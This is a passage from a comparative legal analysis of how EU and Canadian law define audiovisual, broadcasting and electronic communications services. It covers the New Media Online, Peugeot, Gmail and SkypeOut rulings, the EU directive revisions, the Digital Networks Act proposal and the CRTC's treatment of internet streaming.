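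Satellite Today's *Europe Defines Broadcasting* (2005) criticized the judges for repeatedly calling Filmtime a "television service" and Mediakabel a "broadcaster", which seemed to assume what they had to decide. The wording is loose, but their reasoning about simultaneous transmission does not depend on it.

### The 2007 revision: two tiers and a comparison with television

The Commission was more concerned than the Court about competing services having different rules. Later in 2005 it proposed a new directive, warning in its explanation of the proposal, *COM(2005)646* (2005), that the old one would worsen "increasingly unjustifiable differences" in the treatment of identical or similar content.

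*Directive 2007/65/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007) revised the 1989 law, renamed it the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, and introduced the umbrella term "audiovisual media service". The term covers linear services, which follow a schedule set by the provider, and on-demand services, which let viewers pick a programme from the provider's catalogue and choose when to watch it. The directive confirmed the result in *Mediakabel* by listing near-video-on-demand as television, and it also listed live streaming over the internet as television.

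A basic tier of rules applied to both linear and on-demand services, and linear services had further duties. Katsirea (2017), in *Newspaper Websites as Audiovisual Media Services*, quotes the justification for regulating on-demand services more lightly, which is that their viewers have more choice and control and that the two kinds of service differ in their impact on society.

A service had to meet every part of the definition at once. Three parts caused most of the later difficulty:

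- **Editorial responsibility.** Somebody has to control which programmes the service offers. A company that merely transmits other people's programmes is outside the definition.
- **Principal purpose.** The service has to exist mainly to provide programmes that inform, entertain or educate the public. A shop's website with a short advertising clip does not qualify.
- **Likeness to television.** A "programme" had to be comparable in form and content to television broadcasting.

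The recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, add that on-demand services are characteristically "television-like". These services compete with television for the same audience, and their viewers would reasonably expect legal protection. The legislators also called for "programme" to be interpreted in "a dynamic way" as television develops, so the comparison was meant to keep the law current without further amendments.

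The legislators also made two exclusions that caused trouble within a decade. The directive did not cover "electronic versions of newspapers and magazines" or sites where private users shared their own videos. The legislators regarded these sites as mostly non-economic and not in competition with television.

### New Media Online: is a newspaper's video page television?

New Media Online, a company in Innsbruck, ran the website of the Austrian newspaper *Tiroler Tageszeitung*. In 2012 a link marked "Video" led to a separate part of the site with more than 300 clips, which visitors could search and watch in any order. The clips lasted from 30 seconds to several minutes, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *The offer of short videos on a newspaper's website* (2015). The clips included local news, street interviews, sport, film trailers, crafts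 for children and readers' own videos that the editors had selected. Few were connected to the newspaper's articles, and the regional channel Tirol TV had produced some of them.

The Austrian communications authority classed the video page as an on-demand service, which meant New Media Online had to register it. The company replied that the videos were a minor part of a newspaper site and too short to resemble television. It lost its first appeal. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice whether clips like these were "programmes", since traditional television did not offer such collections. It also asked whether to consider the principal purpose of the whole website or only of its video page.

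#### The Advocate General's narrow reading

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion in July 2015. An advocate general advises the Court before it rules, but the judges can disagree. Ó Fathaigh (2015), in *Advocate General considers newspaper website containing video not covered by AVMS Directive*, reports that Szpunar accepted that a literal reading might support the Austrian authority but thought that reading contrary to what the legislators intended.

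Szpunar's main argument was that the law should cover only services that compete directly with television, because legislators had added on-demand services to give companies in the same business similar rules. He meant services that offer the usual contents of a television schedule, such as films, series and sports events, on demand. He saw a multimedia news site as "an entirely new phenomenon" that came from faster networks, not from the development of television.

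He also worried that so many websites contain some video that supervising them all would be "an enormous challenge" for regulators. Katsirea adds that he saw a threat to the freedom of the internet, mainly because national regulators attached registration and reporting requirements, and sometimes fees, to the status.

Szpunar's last objection was that the Austrian approach depended on a website's structure, since it would cover videos in a catalogue but not the same videos scattered among articles. He thought that legislators should amend the law if it ought to protect viewers of online video more widely.

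#### The Court's answer

The Court of Justice disagreed with him in October 2015. It addressed the two questions in turn in its judgment, which the News Media Association's *AVMSD and Online Regulation Briefing* reprints.

On the first question, the judges compared each clip with a television programme, rather than the whole collection with a television schedule. The definition set no minimum length, and television has short programmes too. The clips were aimed at a mass audience and likely to have a clear impact on it. They also competed with regional news and with music and sports channels. The judges therefore found such clips to be "programmes".

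Ten years after the Court refused to consider competing services in *Mediakabel*, it relied on them. It cited the recitals of the revised directive, which made equal rules for services with the same audience one of the law's purposes.

The second question was about the newspaper exclusion. The judges read it as covering videos that merely complement written articles, and refused to exempt every video on a newspaper's site. A broader exemption would let a company avoid the law by putting its video service inside a larger website. The judges also rejected an entity-based approach, in which a regulator would classify everything a company offers based on its activities as a whole. This approach would give odd results when a company expanded or merged, and viewers' protection should not depend on whether video is the provider's main business or a sideline.

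The Court instead considers the video service by itself. The directive applies if the service's content and form are independent of the newspaper's journalism, but not if the videos are an "indissociable complement" to the articles, in particular because of the links between them. The web address cannot decide the question, since a company could redesign its site to get the result it wanted. In this case, few articles linked to the videos, and people could watch most of the videos without reading any articles. The judges thought this suggested a separate service, but left the final decision to the Austrian court.

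#### How much the test settled

Before the ruling, national regulators disagreed about whether newspapers' video pages were audiovisual media services. According to Katsirea, regulators in Denmark, Flemish Belgium, Slovakia and Sweden had decided that they were. In 2011 Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, overturned a finding that the *Sun* newspaper's video section was an on-demand service, partly because the first decision-maker had paid too little attention to the website as a whole. Seven similar findings about other publications then lapsed. Katsirea considers Ofcom's approach indefensible after the 2015 ruling, because the Court settled that the regulator should assess the particular service.

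The ruling did less to stop companies from avoiding regulation through website design. The News Media Association, a trade body for British newspapers, told publishers that embedding videos in articles and adding "many and close links" between the two could help. Woods (2015) asks how close those links would have to be. Szpunar's complaint about website design therefore still partly holds, because links are as much a design choice as a catalogue is. But when a newspaper ties every clip closely to a story, its product also looks less like a television service. Trivial links would be the real abuse, and the Court gave regulators little help in recognising them.

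### Peugeot, a company that wanted to be covered

Three years after New Media Online tried to stay outside the definition of an audiovisual media service, Peugeot's German company argued that it fell within it. In 2014 the company had put a 15-second car advertisement on its YouTube channel without the fuel consumption and emissions figures that car-labelling rules required, and an environmental group, Deutsche Umwelthilfe, took it to court. As Mondaq's *The Audiovisual Media Services Directive* explains, Peugeot relied on a 2003 Commission recommendation that exempted audiovisual media services from those requirements.

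In February 2018 the Court of Justice held that the channel was not an audiovisual media service (Etteldorf, 2018, *Classification of promotional channels on video platforms*). The main reason, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter on European media, was that the channel's purpose was purely commercial, and any function of informing, entertaining or educating was secondary at best. The directive can also cover advertising that is part of a programme, but these videos were not. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Peugeot's appeal.

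The Peugeot and Tyrolean videos were all short and available online on demand. They differed in their principal purpose, so resemblance to television was not enough by itself to bring a video under the directive. The Peugeot case also shows what can happen when one law borrows another's definition. The directive's drafters wrote the definition to determine who should have broadcasting duties, but the car-labelling rules used it to determine who could leave out emissions figures. A broad reading that protected viewers under the directive would have deprived car buyers of information under the labelling rules.

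### Video-sharing platforms, a third category

YouTube itself, as opposed to the channels on it, was still outside the directive. In 2007 the legislators assumed that video-sharing sites did not compete with television. By 2018 they had concluded that social media services "compete for the same audiences and revenues" and influence people's opinions. But even a very dynamic reading of "programme" could not have extended the directive to the platforms, because a platform does not choose most of the videos its users upload and so lacks editorial responsibility for them.

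*Directive (EU) 2018/1808 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) therefore added a separate category, the "video-sharing platform service". Such a service offers programmes or users' videos to the general public, and its provider has no editorial responsibility for them but determines how they are organised. Organising can mean displaying, tagging or sequencing, and an algorithm may do it. The legislators made the lack of editorial responsibility, which had kept platforms outside the law, part of the definition.

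A service can qualify even if video is not its principal purpose, provided that a separable section is devoted to video or that video is an "essential functionality" of the service. The essential functionality test covers social networks unless video is only a minor or ancillary part of what they do. The Commission's first draft was narrower because it required "the storage of a large amount of programmes", as SCL's *Revision of Audiovisual Media Services Directive* notes. The final wording has no such requirement, so regulators do not have to decide what counts as a large amount.

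| | Television | On-demand service | Video-sharing platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the videos | Provider | Provider | Mostly users |
| What the provider organises | A schedule | A catalogue | Display, tags and order of videos |
| Main duties | Basic tier and extra television rules | Basic tier | Protective measures and advertising rules |

A platform's duties follow from what it controls. It has to take suitable measures to protect children from harmful videos, and everyone from incitement to hatred and certain criminal content. These can include tools for reporting videos, age checks and parental controls, in proportion to the platform's size. Under the recitals, the measures should concern how a platform organises content, and the directive rules out general monitoring of what users upload. The duties do not include a quota for European works.

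One video can therefore come under two sets of rules. A YouTube channel is an audiovisual media service if its owner has editorial responsibility and the channel meets the rest of the definition. The owner is then responsible for the content, while YouTube is responsible for how it organises the videos. This resembles Computer II, in which the FCC regulated the telephone line separately from the enhanced service that ran over it.

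The 2018 directive also changed the older categories. The legislators added the Court's test from *New Media Online* to the definition of an audiovisual media service, which now covers a "dissociable section" of a service. They kept the exclusion for clips embedded in a newspaper's editorial content, and made the protection of children more similar across television and on-demand services. They also removed the comparison with television from the definition of "programme", which now covers items of any length and names "video clips" as an example.

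### What the comparison with television gained and lost

For eleven years, the comparison with television meant that two companies offering similar videos to the same audience could have similar duties, even if one began as a newspaper and the other as a broadcaster. It also let regulators deal with an unfamiliar product without waiting for new legislation. For example, the Austrian authority classified a website of short clips five years after legislators wrote the definition, and the Court upheld its general approach.

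The comparison was less reliable because television was changing too. Some of the Tyrolean clips also appeared on Tirol TV's own website, and the Court used this overlap as evidence of competition with broadcasters, so it was partly comparing one website with another. Katsirea expected internet-connected televisions and viewing on phones to make similarity to television "progressively irrelevant", and reported that the Dutch regulator already paid little attention to it.

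A definition that depends on comparison with other services is hard to apply in advance. Mediakabel could classify Filmtime by looking at its own signal, but New Media Online had to know what broadcasters were doing, and their decisions could change its legal position. The EU AI Act creates a similar difficulty for developers because it relies partly on comparing their models with the most advanced ones.

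A moving reference point also allows a law's scope to grow without a vote. Szpunar's strongest argument was that the legislators should decide whether to regulate news sites, and a court that extends "television" to those sites makes part of that decision itself. The Court read the text better, since the legislators had asked for a dynamic interpretation. They adopted the Court's test in 2018, but they could easily have rejected it, and companies would by then have spent three years under the wider rule.

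Viewers' expectations are not a much steadier guide. Research for Ofcom, which Katsirea cites, found that people were most often mistaken about regulatory protection for video on news websites. This supports covering such sites, because viewers thought they had protection they lacked. It also means the law's scope depends partly on misunderstandings of the law, which better public information could remove.

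The test was also too narrow, because a service can cause harm without resembling television. On video-sharing sites, children could come across violent or hateful videos that no broadcaster would have shown. Katsirea would base future rules on a service's social and political impact and its power to form opinions. These criteria are closer to the law's purpose, but they would be much harder for regulators to measure than the presence of a schedule or a catalogue. The 2018 legislators took a middle course, giving competition and influence as reasons for covering platforms but defining platforms by what they do with videos.

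### The review due in December 2026

The 2018 directive requires the Commission to evaluate the law by 19 December 2026 and to propose changes where appropriate. The Commission began collecting evidence in November 2025. Agence Europe's *Commission launches call for evidence* (2025) lists connected televisions, audiences moving to online platforms and the rise of influencers among the Commission's reasons. The European Commission's *Call for evidence for an evaluation and impact assessment run in parallel* (2025) gives the third quarter of 2026 as the planned date for a legislative proposal.

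A public consultation opened in February 2026 and closed on 1 May. Reed Smith's *European Commission launches public consultation* (2026) quotes the Commission as wanting simpler advertising rules, better protection of children on video-sharing platforms, and a more level playing field between "traditional and new digital players". The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue* (2026) reports that several broadcasters and other interested parties stressed at a meeting with the Commission that the directive should fit with the Digital Services Act, which also regulates large platforms. In July, the European Media Board, which brings together national media regulators, supported revising the directive (*The Media Board presents its suggestions for a revision of the AVMSD*, 2026).

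Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026) reported that on 23 November 2026 a Commission vice-president announced that the proposed revision would be delayed until the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation is still legally due on 19 December, but it may also be late because the Commission has been preparing it together with the proposal.

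## European Union: from carrying signals to messaging and internet calls

The directives on television and video regulate what people watch. A separate set of EU laws covers the networks that carry films, calls and messages, and the communications services that run over them. In 2002 the EU rebuilt these laws around a new Framework Directive. It cited convergence as the reason in the directive's recitals and concluded that "all transmission networks and services should be covered by a single regulatory framework". Content stayed under its own rules. Member states also had to take "the utmost account" of the desirability of technologically neutral regulation.

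### Neutral between networks, but tied to carrying signals

The directive applied to any "electronic communications service", meaning a service "normally provided for remuneration" that consisted "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" on electronic communications networks. The network could use wires, radio, light or any other electromagnetic means, so a telephone company remained covered if it replaced its copper lines with fibre or moved its calls onto the internet. The definition excluded services that provided content or exercised editorial control over it, as well as information society services that did not consist mainly in conveying signals.

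The definition specified a technical act, carrying signals, rather than a particular network. This mattered little while the company that sold a telephone call usually carried it too. Later, software companies could offer calls and messages over the internet while others carried most of the signals. The directive covered a mobile company's text messages, but it was unclear whether it covered an app used for the same purpose.

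The words "wholly or mainly" also raised the same difficulty the FCC had with hybrid services in Computer I. An email service stores, sorts and searches messages as well as sending them, and the directive gave no measure for weighing these functions against each other. Its drafters apparently expected it to cover email, because a recital lists "electronic mail conveyance services" among the covered services.

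### Gmail

In July 2012 the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, decided that Gmail was a telecommunications service and ordered Google to register it. Google objected and lost, first before the regulator and then in 2015 before an administrative court in Cologne. On appeal, a higher court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the EU definition.

The judgment, *Google LLC v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2019), describes how the service works. When a user sends an email, Google's servers find the recipient's mail server, split the message into packets and put them on the open internet. The packets then cross other companies' networks by a route that can change at any time and that the sender cannot control.

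Google compared itself to an online bank, which also needs signals to reach its customers but relies on internet providers to convey them. The regulator answered that email is impossible without conveying signals, and that it did not matter who conveyed them. The Cologne court had taken a more functional view, holding that Google used the internet providers' work for its own ends and that Gmail's main purpose was communication with other people.

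The Court of Justice ruled for Google on 13 June 2019. The judges accepted that Google conveys some signals, as the company had confirmed at the hearing. But they found that internet providers and the operators of the internet's networks did most of the conveying and were responsible for it. Google's part in addressing, splitting and uploading messages was not enough to make Gmail a service consisting "wholly or mainly" in conveyance. The judges did not explain how their ruling fitted with the recital on email.

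Google also had its own network in Germany, which carried some Gmail traffic. As in *New Media Online*, the judges classified the service rather than the company. They held that Google might have to register as the operator of that network, but that this did not make all its online services electronic communications services.

### SkypeOut

Eight days earlier, the same five judges had reached the opposite result for SkypeOut, a paid feature of the Skype program that let people call ordinary landline and mobile numbers over the internet. According to the judgment, *Skype v IBPT* (2019), the Belgian regulator first asked Skype in 2011 to register. Skype replied that it had no activities in Belgium and transmitted no signals itself. In 2016 the regulator fined it €223,454, and Skype went to court.

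On a SkypeOut call, the caller's internet provider carried the voice signals to a gateway between the internet and the telephone network, and telephone companies carried them from there to the number dialled. Skype did not carry the signals itself. However, the Court had held in *UPC DTH* (2014), a case about satellite television, that a provider does not need its own infrastructure as long as it is responsible to its customers for the transmission.

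The judges found that Skype was responsible for the second leg. Skype had contracts with telephone companies and paid them to complete the calls, which could not have gone through otherwise. Those companies had no contract with Skype's users, so Skype was responsible to the users for the service they had paid for.

Skype's terms of service disclaimed responsibility for transmission, but the judges gave this no weight, because otherwise any company could escape the directive by adding a clause to its contracts. They also thought it irrelevant that people could use Skype without SkypeOut and that SkypeOut was an information society service as well. The two EU categories could overlap, whereas the FCC has treated its two as mutually exclusive.

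*SkypeOut is subject to the Electronic Communications Act* (2019), a summary by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, lists other duties besides registration, on data protection, security, access to emergency services and the telecoms ombudsman.

### Who was responsible for the signals

Together, the judgments meant that a company was covered if it bought transmission from telephone companies and resold it as part of its own service, but not if it only put data on the open internet.

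The reasoning behind this line is not entirely consistent. In the Skype case, the telephone companies could not be responsible to users because they had no contract with them. In the Gmail case, the judges placed part of the responsibility on the operators of the internet's networks, most of which have no contract with a given Gmail user either. A simpler explanation for the two results is that telephone companies charge for completing a call, so somebody has to arrange and pay for that. Skype did so for SkypeOut calls, whereas nobody has to for an email.

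Payments between networks are a poor guide to what users need from a communications service. A Skype user could call a friend's mobile number through SkypeOut, or call the same friend's computer for free. The directive covered the first call, and a passing remark in the Skype judgment seems to exclude the second, along with instant messages, but the user had the same interest in privacy in both calls. The distinction makes more sense for emergency calls, because people expect to reach the emergency services from anything that works like a telephone.

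The definition also determined matters largely outside telecoms regulation. In Germany, federal and state authorities share responsibility for supervising data protection, and the federal commissioner supervises telecommunications services. After the Gmail ruling, the authorities had to decide again who supervised webmail, and they did so in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Sachliche Zuständigkeit für E-Mail und andere Over-the-top (OTT)-Dienste* (2019).

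### The 2018 Code had already changed the definition

By the time of the two judgments, EU legislators had already adopted the European Electronic Communications Code, which made much of the dispute obsolete. They adopted it in December 2018 and gave member states until December 2020 to write it into national law. Clifford Chance's *Google's Gmail does not constitute an "electronic communications service"* (2020) reports that the German court ruled for Google in February 2020. The ruling ended a seven-year dispute over a definition that was due to be replaced ten months later.

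The Code kept "electronic communications service" as its umbrella term but divided it into three kinds. One is internet access. Another is the old category of services that consist wholly or mainly in conveying signals, which now mainly covers things like broadcast transmission and connections between machines. The new category is the "interpersonal communications service", which lets a limited number of people exchange information directly and interactively, with the participants deciding who receives it.

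An email to three colleagues fits this description regardless of who carries the signals, but a public blog does not, because its author does not choose the readers. According to the Code's recitals, people were replacing telephone calls and text messages with online services that did the same job, so a purely technical definition would no longer protect them equally.

Legislators then split interpersonal services by their use of telephone numbers. A number-based service connects to numbers in a public numbering plan, or lets users call them. SkypeOut was an example. A number-independent service does neither, and LexGO's *Gmail : not a telecom operator under EU law* places Gmail in this group. WhatsApp asks users for a telephone number at sign-up, but under the recitals, using a number merely to identify someone does not make a service number-based.

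| | Number-based | Number-independent |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Telephone calls, text messages, SkypeOut | Webmail, messaging apps |
| General authorisation, the standing conditions for telecoms companies | Yes | No |
| Access to emergency services | Yes, if users can call ordinary numbers | No general duty |
| Security duties | Yes | Yes, usually lighter |
| Duty to connect with competing services | Regulators can impose it | Only in exceptional cases, for services with wide reach |

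Number-based services have heavier duties because, according to the recitals, they benefit from a public system in which any number can reach any other. The use of numbers is still a technical test, but it relates more closely to some of the duties, most clearly those on emergency calls, than the conveyance of signals did. Numbers matter less for security, and legislators gave security duties to services with and without them. The FCC had taken a similar approach to Vonage, though without classifying its service.

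As a side effect, the new definition widened the scope of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The directive relied on the telecoms definition, so from December 2020 it also covered webmail and messaging apps. Some companies had been voluntarily scanning users' messages for child sexual abuse material, and the change made it unclear whether this was legal. In 2021 legislators passed a temporary exemption to let the scanning continue. Peugeot's dispute over emissions figures also arose from a definition that one law took from another.

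### What stayed unclear

Most users pay nothing for Gmail, but both the old and new definitions cover only services "normally provided for remuneration". The German court had asked whether advertising or personal data could count as payment. The Court of Justice did not answer, because Gmail fell outside the old definition on other grounds. The Code's recitals treat both as remuneration, but recitals only help to interpret the law.

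It is still unclear whether a messaging app such as Signal, which runs on donations, would be covered. Morrison Foerster's *Highest EU Court* reports that the German court also asked whether "normally" refers to the particular service or to comparable services in general. Signal might not be covered if the word refers to the particular service, but it would be if the word refers to comparable services, because its competitors earn money from their users.

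The Code also excludes a service if communication is only a minor, ancillary feature of something else. The recitals suggest that an online game's chat channel might be excluded, depending on its features. But some players may use the chat more than they play, and the Code does not specify when a feature stops being minor. A similar question is when a newspaper's videos become a separate service.

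The duties were not entirely settled either. Davis Wright Tremaine (2019), a US law firm, expected the Code to give webmail security duties and "perhaps" duties on law enforcement access. The Commission has acknowledged that national governments finished adopting the Code only in 2024, more than three years late (Euronews, 2026). In the meantime, a messaging app could have different duties in neighbouring countries.

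### The Digital Networks Act

On 21 January 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the Code. The new law would be a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation (De Luca, 2026, *Digital networks act legislation*). That would prevent a repeat of the delay.

The proposal appears to leave the Code's main distinction in place. According to Conventus Law, the scope of the general authorisation would be "unchanged", and number-independent services would remain outside it. JD Supra's *From Telecoms to “Digital Networks”* reports that regulators could require number-independent messaging services with significant reach to work with one another, a power that already exists in limited form under the Code.

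Some technology companies expect a larger change. *The Digital Networks Act's Scope Creep* (2026) argues that Article 9 of the proposal would bring more companies under the general authorisation and open a route to "network fees", which telecoms operators have long wanted from the companies whose videos and other content fill their networks. The post appeared on a blog run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that challenged Computer II in court and whose members include companies that might have to pay the fees.

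Michal Kobosko, the member leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, has suggested a new category. His draft report would define a "Significant Traffic Provider" as any company that originates or delivers at least 2% of the internet traffic reaching users in the EU, averaged over peak hours in the previous calendar year. The definition would apply whether or not the company conveyed signals for others or let people exchange messages.

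*The Digital Networks Act’s Wrong Turn* (2026), from the same blog, calls the threshold arbitrary and asks how anyone would measure 2% of a decentralised internet. Almost any numerical threshold could be called arbitrary. The measurement problem is more serious, because a company can count its own traffic but needs everyone else's figures to work out its share. At the end of October 2026 the draft was still awaiting committee amendments, and Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it can become law.

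## Canada and Australia: broad definitions limited by exemption and company size

Kobosko's 2% threshold would select companies by size, whatever communications service they offered. Canada and Australia came to size tests through broadcasting law. Both countries began with definitions of broadcasting that covered almost any network, then kept internet services out of the resulting rules. Canada exempted these services for nearly 24 years, while Australia removed internet streaming from the definition. When each country later decided that streaming companies should help pay for local programmes, it needed a way to exclude the small ones.

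### Canada's 1991 definitions

Canada's Broadcasting Act of 1991 defined broadcasting as "any transmission of programs" for "reception by the public", whether over the air, by cable or by any "other means of telecommunication". It defined programs as sounds or visual images "intended to inform, enlighten or entertain". The Act excluded images that consisted "predominantly of alphanumeric text" and transmissions made solely for display in a public place.

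The Canadian definition had none of the limits that European legislators used. The 1989 directive excluded services supplied on individual demand, and the 2007 directive required editorial responsibility and a resemblance to television. Read literally, the Canadian definition treated a home video on a personal web page as a program, and sending it to visitors as broadcasting.

The Act also limited its reach through exemptions. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), which regulates both industries, had to exempt broadcasters from licensing if their compliance would not contribute "in a material manner" to the country's broadcasting policy. An exemption order leaves a service inside the legal definition but excuses it from some or all of the rules. Parliament could therefore write a broad definition and let the regulator decide which of the services it covered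 needed supervision.

Much of that policy concerned Canadian content ("Cancon"). American producers could recover most of their costs at home, but licence fees in Canada covered only a fraction of the cost of making a Canadian programme. Canadian broadcasters therefore bought profitable American shows, and the CRTC required them to spend part of their income on Canadian ones.

### The 1999 report on new media

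In 1995 the CRTC told the government that the Act would probably capture many new services. Nobody clarified which ones, and companies complained that the uncertainty made it harder to raise money. In July 1998 the CRTC opened an inquiry, which drew more than 1,000 written contributions. It published the resulting report, *New Media*, in May 1999.

Several parties argued that nothing on the internet could be broadcasting. Some said there was no "transmission", because the user starts the delivery. The CRTC answered that data still travels from a server to a user's machine, and that the definition "is, and was intended to be, technologically neutral". Others said a personal computer was not a "broadcasting receiving apparatus", but the Act covered any device capable of receiving broadcasts. Still others argued that the internet is a public place. The CRTC replied that programs pass through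 cyberspace and arrive somewhere physical, such as a home or an office.

The most important objection was that internet users do not all receive a program at once. The European Court of Justice would later make simultaneous transmission the test of television in *Mediakabel*, but the CRTC saw no such requirement in the Canadian Act. Parliament could have excluded on-demand programs but had not, so a film sent to one household at a time was still for "reception by the public".

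Two large groups of services did fall outside the definition. One was anything made up mainly of text, which in 1999 was most of the internet. The other was content that users could customize to a significant degree. If users create "their own uniquely tailored content", the CRTC reasoned, nobody is transmitting a program to the public. Choosing a camera angle or the background lighting would not be enough, because viewers would still have much the same experience. (Lawyers now have to ask what this rule means for video that an AI model generates for one person.)

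The text exclusion was easy to apply to the websites of the time, but it had little to do with harm. The CRTC noted that most hate propaganda online was text and therefore beyond its powers under the Act. The same words read aloud in a video would have been a program. "Predominantly" was also as hard to measure as it had been in Computer I.

### The evidence for the exemption, and a forecast about video

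Internet audio and video still fell within the definition, but the CRTC decided to exempt all of it. It found that the conditions that had justified Canadian content rules did not exist online. Canadian sites made up about 5% of all websites, demand for local information was strong, and nobody had convincingly shown that Canadian material was hard to find.

Broadcasters also showed little sign of damage. Weekly television viewing had fallen by about 1.7 hours from 24 hours in 1986, but the CRTC thought the causes were too complex to blame the decline on the internet. Radio advertising revenue had risen every year since 1993, and television's had grown steadily for two decades. Only about a fifth of Canadians had internet access.

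The count of websites was the weakest of these figures because it measured how many sites existed, not what people spent time on. The CRTC partly recognised this. It attributed the abundance of Canadian material to the low cost of producing text, and expected market forces to keep supplying such material "if the Internet remains primarily a text-based, information medium".

Participants disagreed about how long that would last. Some saw no evidence that the internet could carry anything close to broadcast-quality video within a decade. Others thought online services might replace traditional media within seven years. The CRTC did not choose a date, but said the effect on television audiences would be limited at least until the internet could distribute high-quality video. It also said new media might develop in ways unlike broadcasting.

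The shorter forecast was more accurate about the technology. YouTube opened in 2005, and Netflix began streaming in Canada in 2010. Some participants had also foreseen the business problem. They expected studios such as Disney to send films directly to foreign viewers from servers in the United States, depriving Canadian broadcasters of the American shows whose profits paid for Canadian ones. The CRTC recorded this prediction alongside several that were more optimistic, and concluded that it did not need to act.

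That decision was defensible in 1999, because the CRTC had reasonably good evidence about conditions at the time and openly stated what its optimism depended on. It was harder to ensure that someone would review the decision when the facts changed.

### An exemption that kept being renewed

The CRTC's *Exemption order for new media broadcasting undertakings* (1999) followed in December and imposed no terms or conditions. "Undertaking" is the Act's word for a business or operation. Several parties warned that the market might change radically and asked for a review sooner than the usual five years. The CRTC refused, because a shorter period could create uncertainty and stifle growth.

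The order exempted activities rather than whole companies. If a television company ran a website, the website was exempt, but the company's television licence kept all its conditions. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar choice in *New Media Online* sixteen years later.

The CRTC clarified and extended the exemption several times in the following years but did not complete its broad review until June 2009. By then 93% of Canadian households could get broadband and 48% had it, according to the CRTC's *Review of broadcasting in new media* (2009). Technology for delivering high-quality programmes online was in commercial use.

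The CRTC kept the exemption anyway. Broadcasters said that the internet complemented their channels, for example by letting viewers catch up on missed programmes, and that they needed freedom from regulation to compete with foreign sites. Artists' and writers' groups and unions wanted the exemption revoked, but the CRTC found that they had not shown what licensing would achieve. Its conclusion, reached fifteen months before Netflix arrived in Canada, rested "to a significant degree" on the lack of any successful business model for online broadcasting.

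Waiting for a business model to succeed makes it harder to regulate, because by then the companies behind it have customers, lawyers and a settled expectation that the rules do not apply to them. But a regulator that had tried to predict the model in 2009 might well have guessed wrong and written rules for broadcasters' catch-up sites.

In its 2009 decision, the CRTC widened the exemption to include all broadcasting sent to mobile devices, so that a service's treatment would not depend on the technique used to deliver it. It also proposed reporting requirements and a ban on undue preference, which would stop a service from unfairly favouring some companies over others. The CRTC could do this because exempt services were still legally broadcasting. It promised another review within five years.

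### Are internet providers broadcasters?

In the 2009 review, cultural groups had asked for a levy on internet providers that would go towards a fund for Canadian online programmes. The providers said that the Act did not apply to them. The CRTC saw no need for the fund, but it referred the legal question to the Federal Court of Appeal. Justice Noël, who wrote the court's reasons, described the question as whether retail internet providers carry on "broadcasting undertakings" when they act "in their role as ISPs" (internet service providers).

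York University's *Interpreting the Message in Reference re Broadcasting Act* (2012) describes how the cultural groups behind the levy used the wording of the Act to argue that providers were broadcasting. A provider's network carries films to the public by a "means of telecommunication", and the Act's definition of broadcasting did not mention choosing the films.

The court ruled that internet providers do not become broadcasting undertakings by providing internet access, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in February 2012. CircleID's *ISPs Are Not Broadcasters, Says Supreme Court of Canada* (2012) quotes the main reason, that the Act's terms do not cover companies that "merely provide the mode of transmission". The judges inferred from the Act's purposes that a broadcasting undertaking has some control over programming. Law Times' *ISPs do not carry on "broadcasting undertakings" by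 providing access through Internet* summarises the ruling as finding that internet providers take no part in selecting, originating or packaging programming.

In the passages that Sookman (2012) reproduces, the Supreme Court based this idea on a case from before the internet, which described the owners of telephone wires as "utterly ignorant of the nature of the message". It also relied on a 2004 copyright ruling that treated internet providers as conduits.

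In the Gmail case, a company fell outside EU telecoms law, which regulated transmission, because it did too little of the transmission itself. Canadian broadcasting law regulated programmes, so companies that only carried them fell outside it. The two results are therefore consistent. The Canadian ruling also shows how a court can narrow a broad definition by looking at the law's purpose. Streaming services such as Netflix stayed within the definition because they select what they offer, but they were still exempt.

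### The Online Streaming Act

In April 2023, the Government of Canada's *Online Streaming Act* (2023) added a class to the Broadcasting Act, the "online undertaking", which transmits or retransmits programs "over the Internet for reception by the public". It also specified in the definition of broadcasting that a transmission may be "scheduled or on demand", as the CRTC had concluded in 1999. The definition of "program" in the current text, the Government of Canada's *Broadcasting Act* (2026), is still the one that the CRTC quoted in its 1999 report.

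An online undertaking does not need a licence, but the CRTC can issue orders that impose conditions on it and require it to spend money on Canadian programmes. Foreign online undertakings must contribute "in an equitable manner" to Canadian programming and make the greatest practicable use of Canadian talent.

The broad definition of broadcasting remained technology-neutral, but the new class within it, online undertakings, is technology-specific. The older classes exclude online undertakings, so a channel that moved from cable to the internet would change class and no longer need a licence for the same programmes. The effect may be small in practice, because the CRTC can impose similar conditions by order.

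The definition was broad enough to worry people who had nothing to do with television. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, noted when the Act passed that it could capture social media platforms as well as streaming services. Parliament had dealt with part of this by writing exclusions:

- People who upload videos to a social media service do not become broadcasters by doing so, and the service does not count as controlling what they upload. The Act leaves those videos alone unless a regulation says otherwise.
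- A business mainly engaged in something else can send its clients programs directly related to that business.
- Schools, universities, public libraries, museums and performing arts venues can put programs online as part of their operations.

The "unless" in the exclusion for user uploads left room for a later extension, which a regulation could make without a new Act.

In September 2023 the CRTC repealed the exemption, by then called the Digital Media Exemption Order, as its *Consultation about exemption orders and basic conditions of service* (2023) records. Its *Review of exemption orders and transition from conditions of exemption* (2023) replaced the order with basic conditions, including duties to supply information, but exempted services that offer only video games or only audiobooks from those duties. Both kinds of service send the public sounds or images meant to entertain, so the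 broad definition covers them, and the regulator again had to judge which services mattered.

### Revenue lines

The CRTC used company revenue to decide which obligations applied to which online undertakings. Its registration rules (CRTC, 2023) exempted any service whose ownership group had less than C$10 million a year in Canadian broadcasting revenue, so a company could not qualify by splitting itself into small services.

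In 2024 the CRTC decided that online services with at least C$25 million in annual revenue must pay 5% of that revenue towards Canadian content. The requirement applied only to "unaffiliated" services, which have no tie to a licensed Canadian broadcaster. Film and television streamers were to pay 2% to the Canada Media Fund, 1.5% to a fund for local news, and 1.5% to the Indigenous Screen Office and several production funds.

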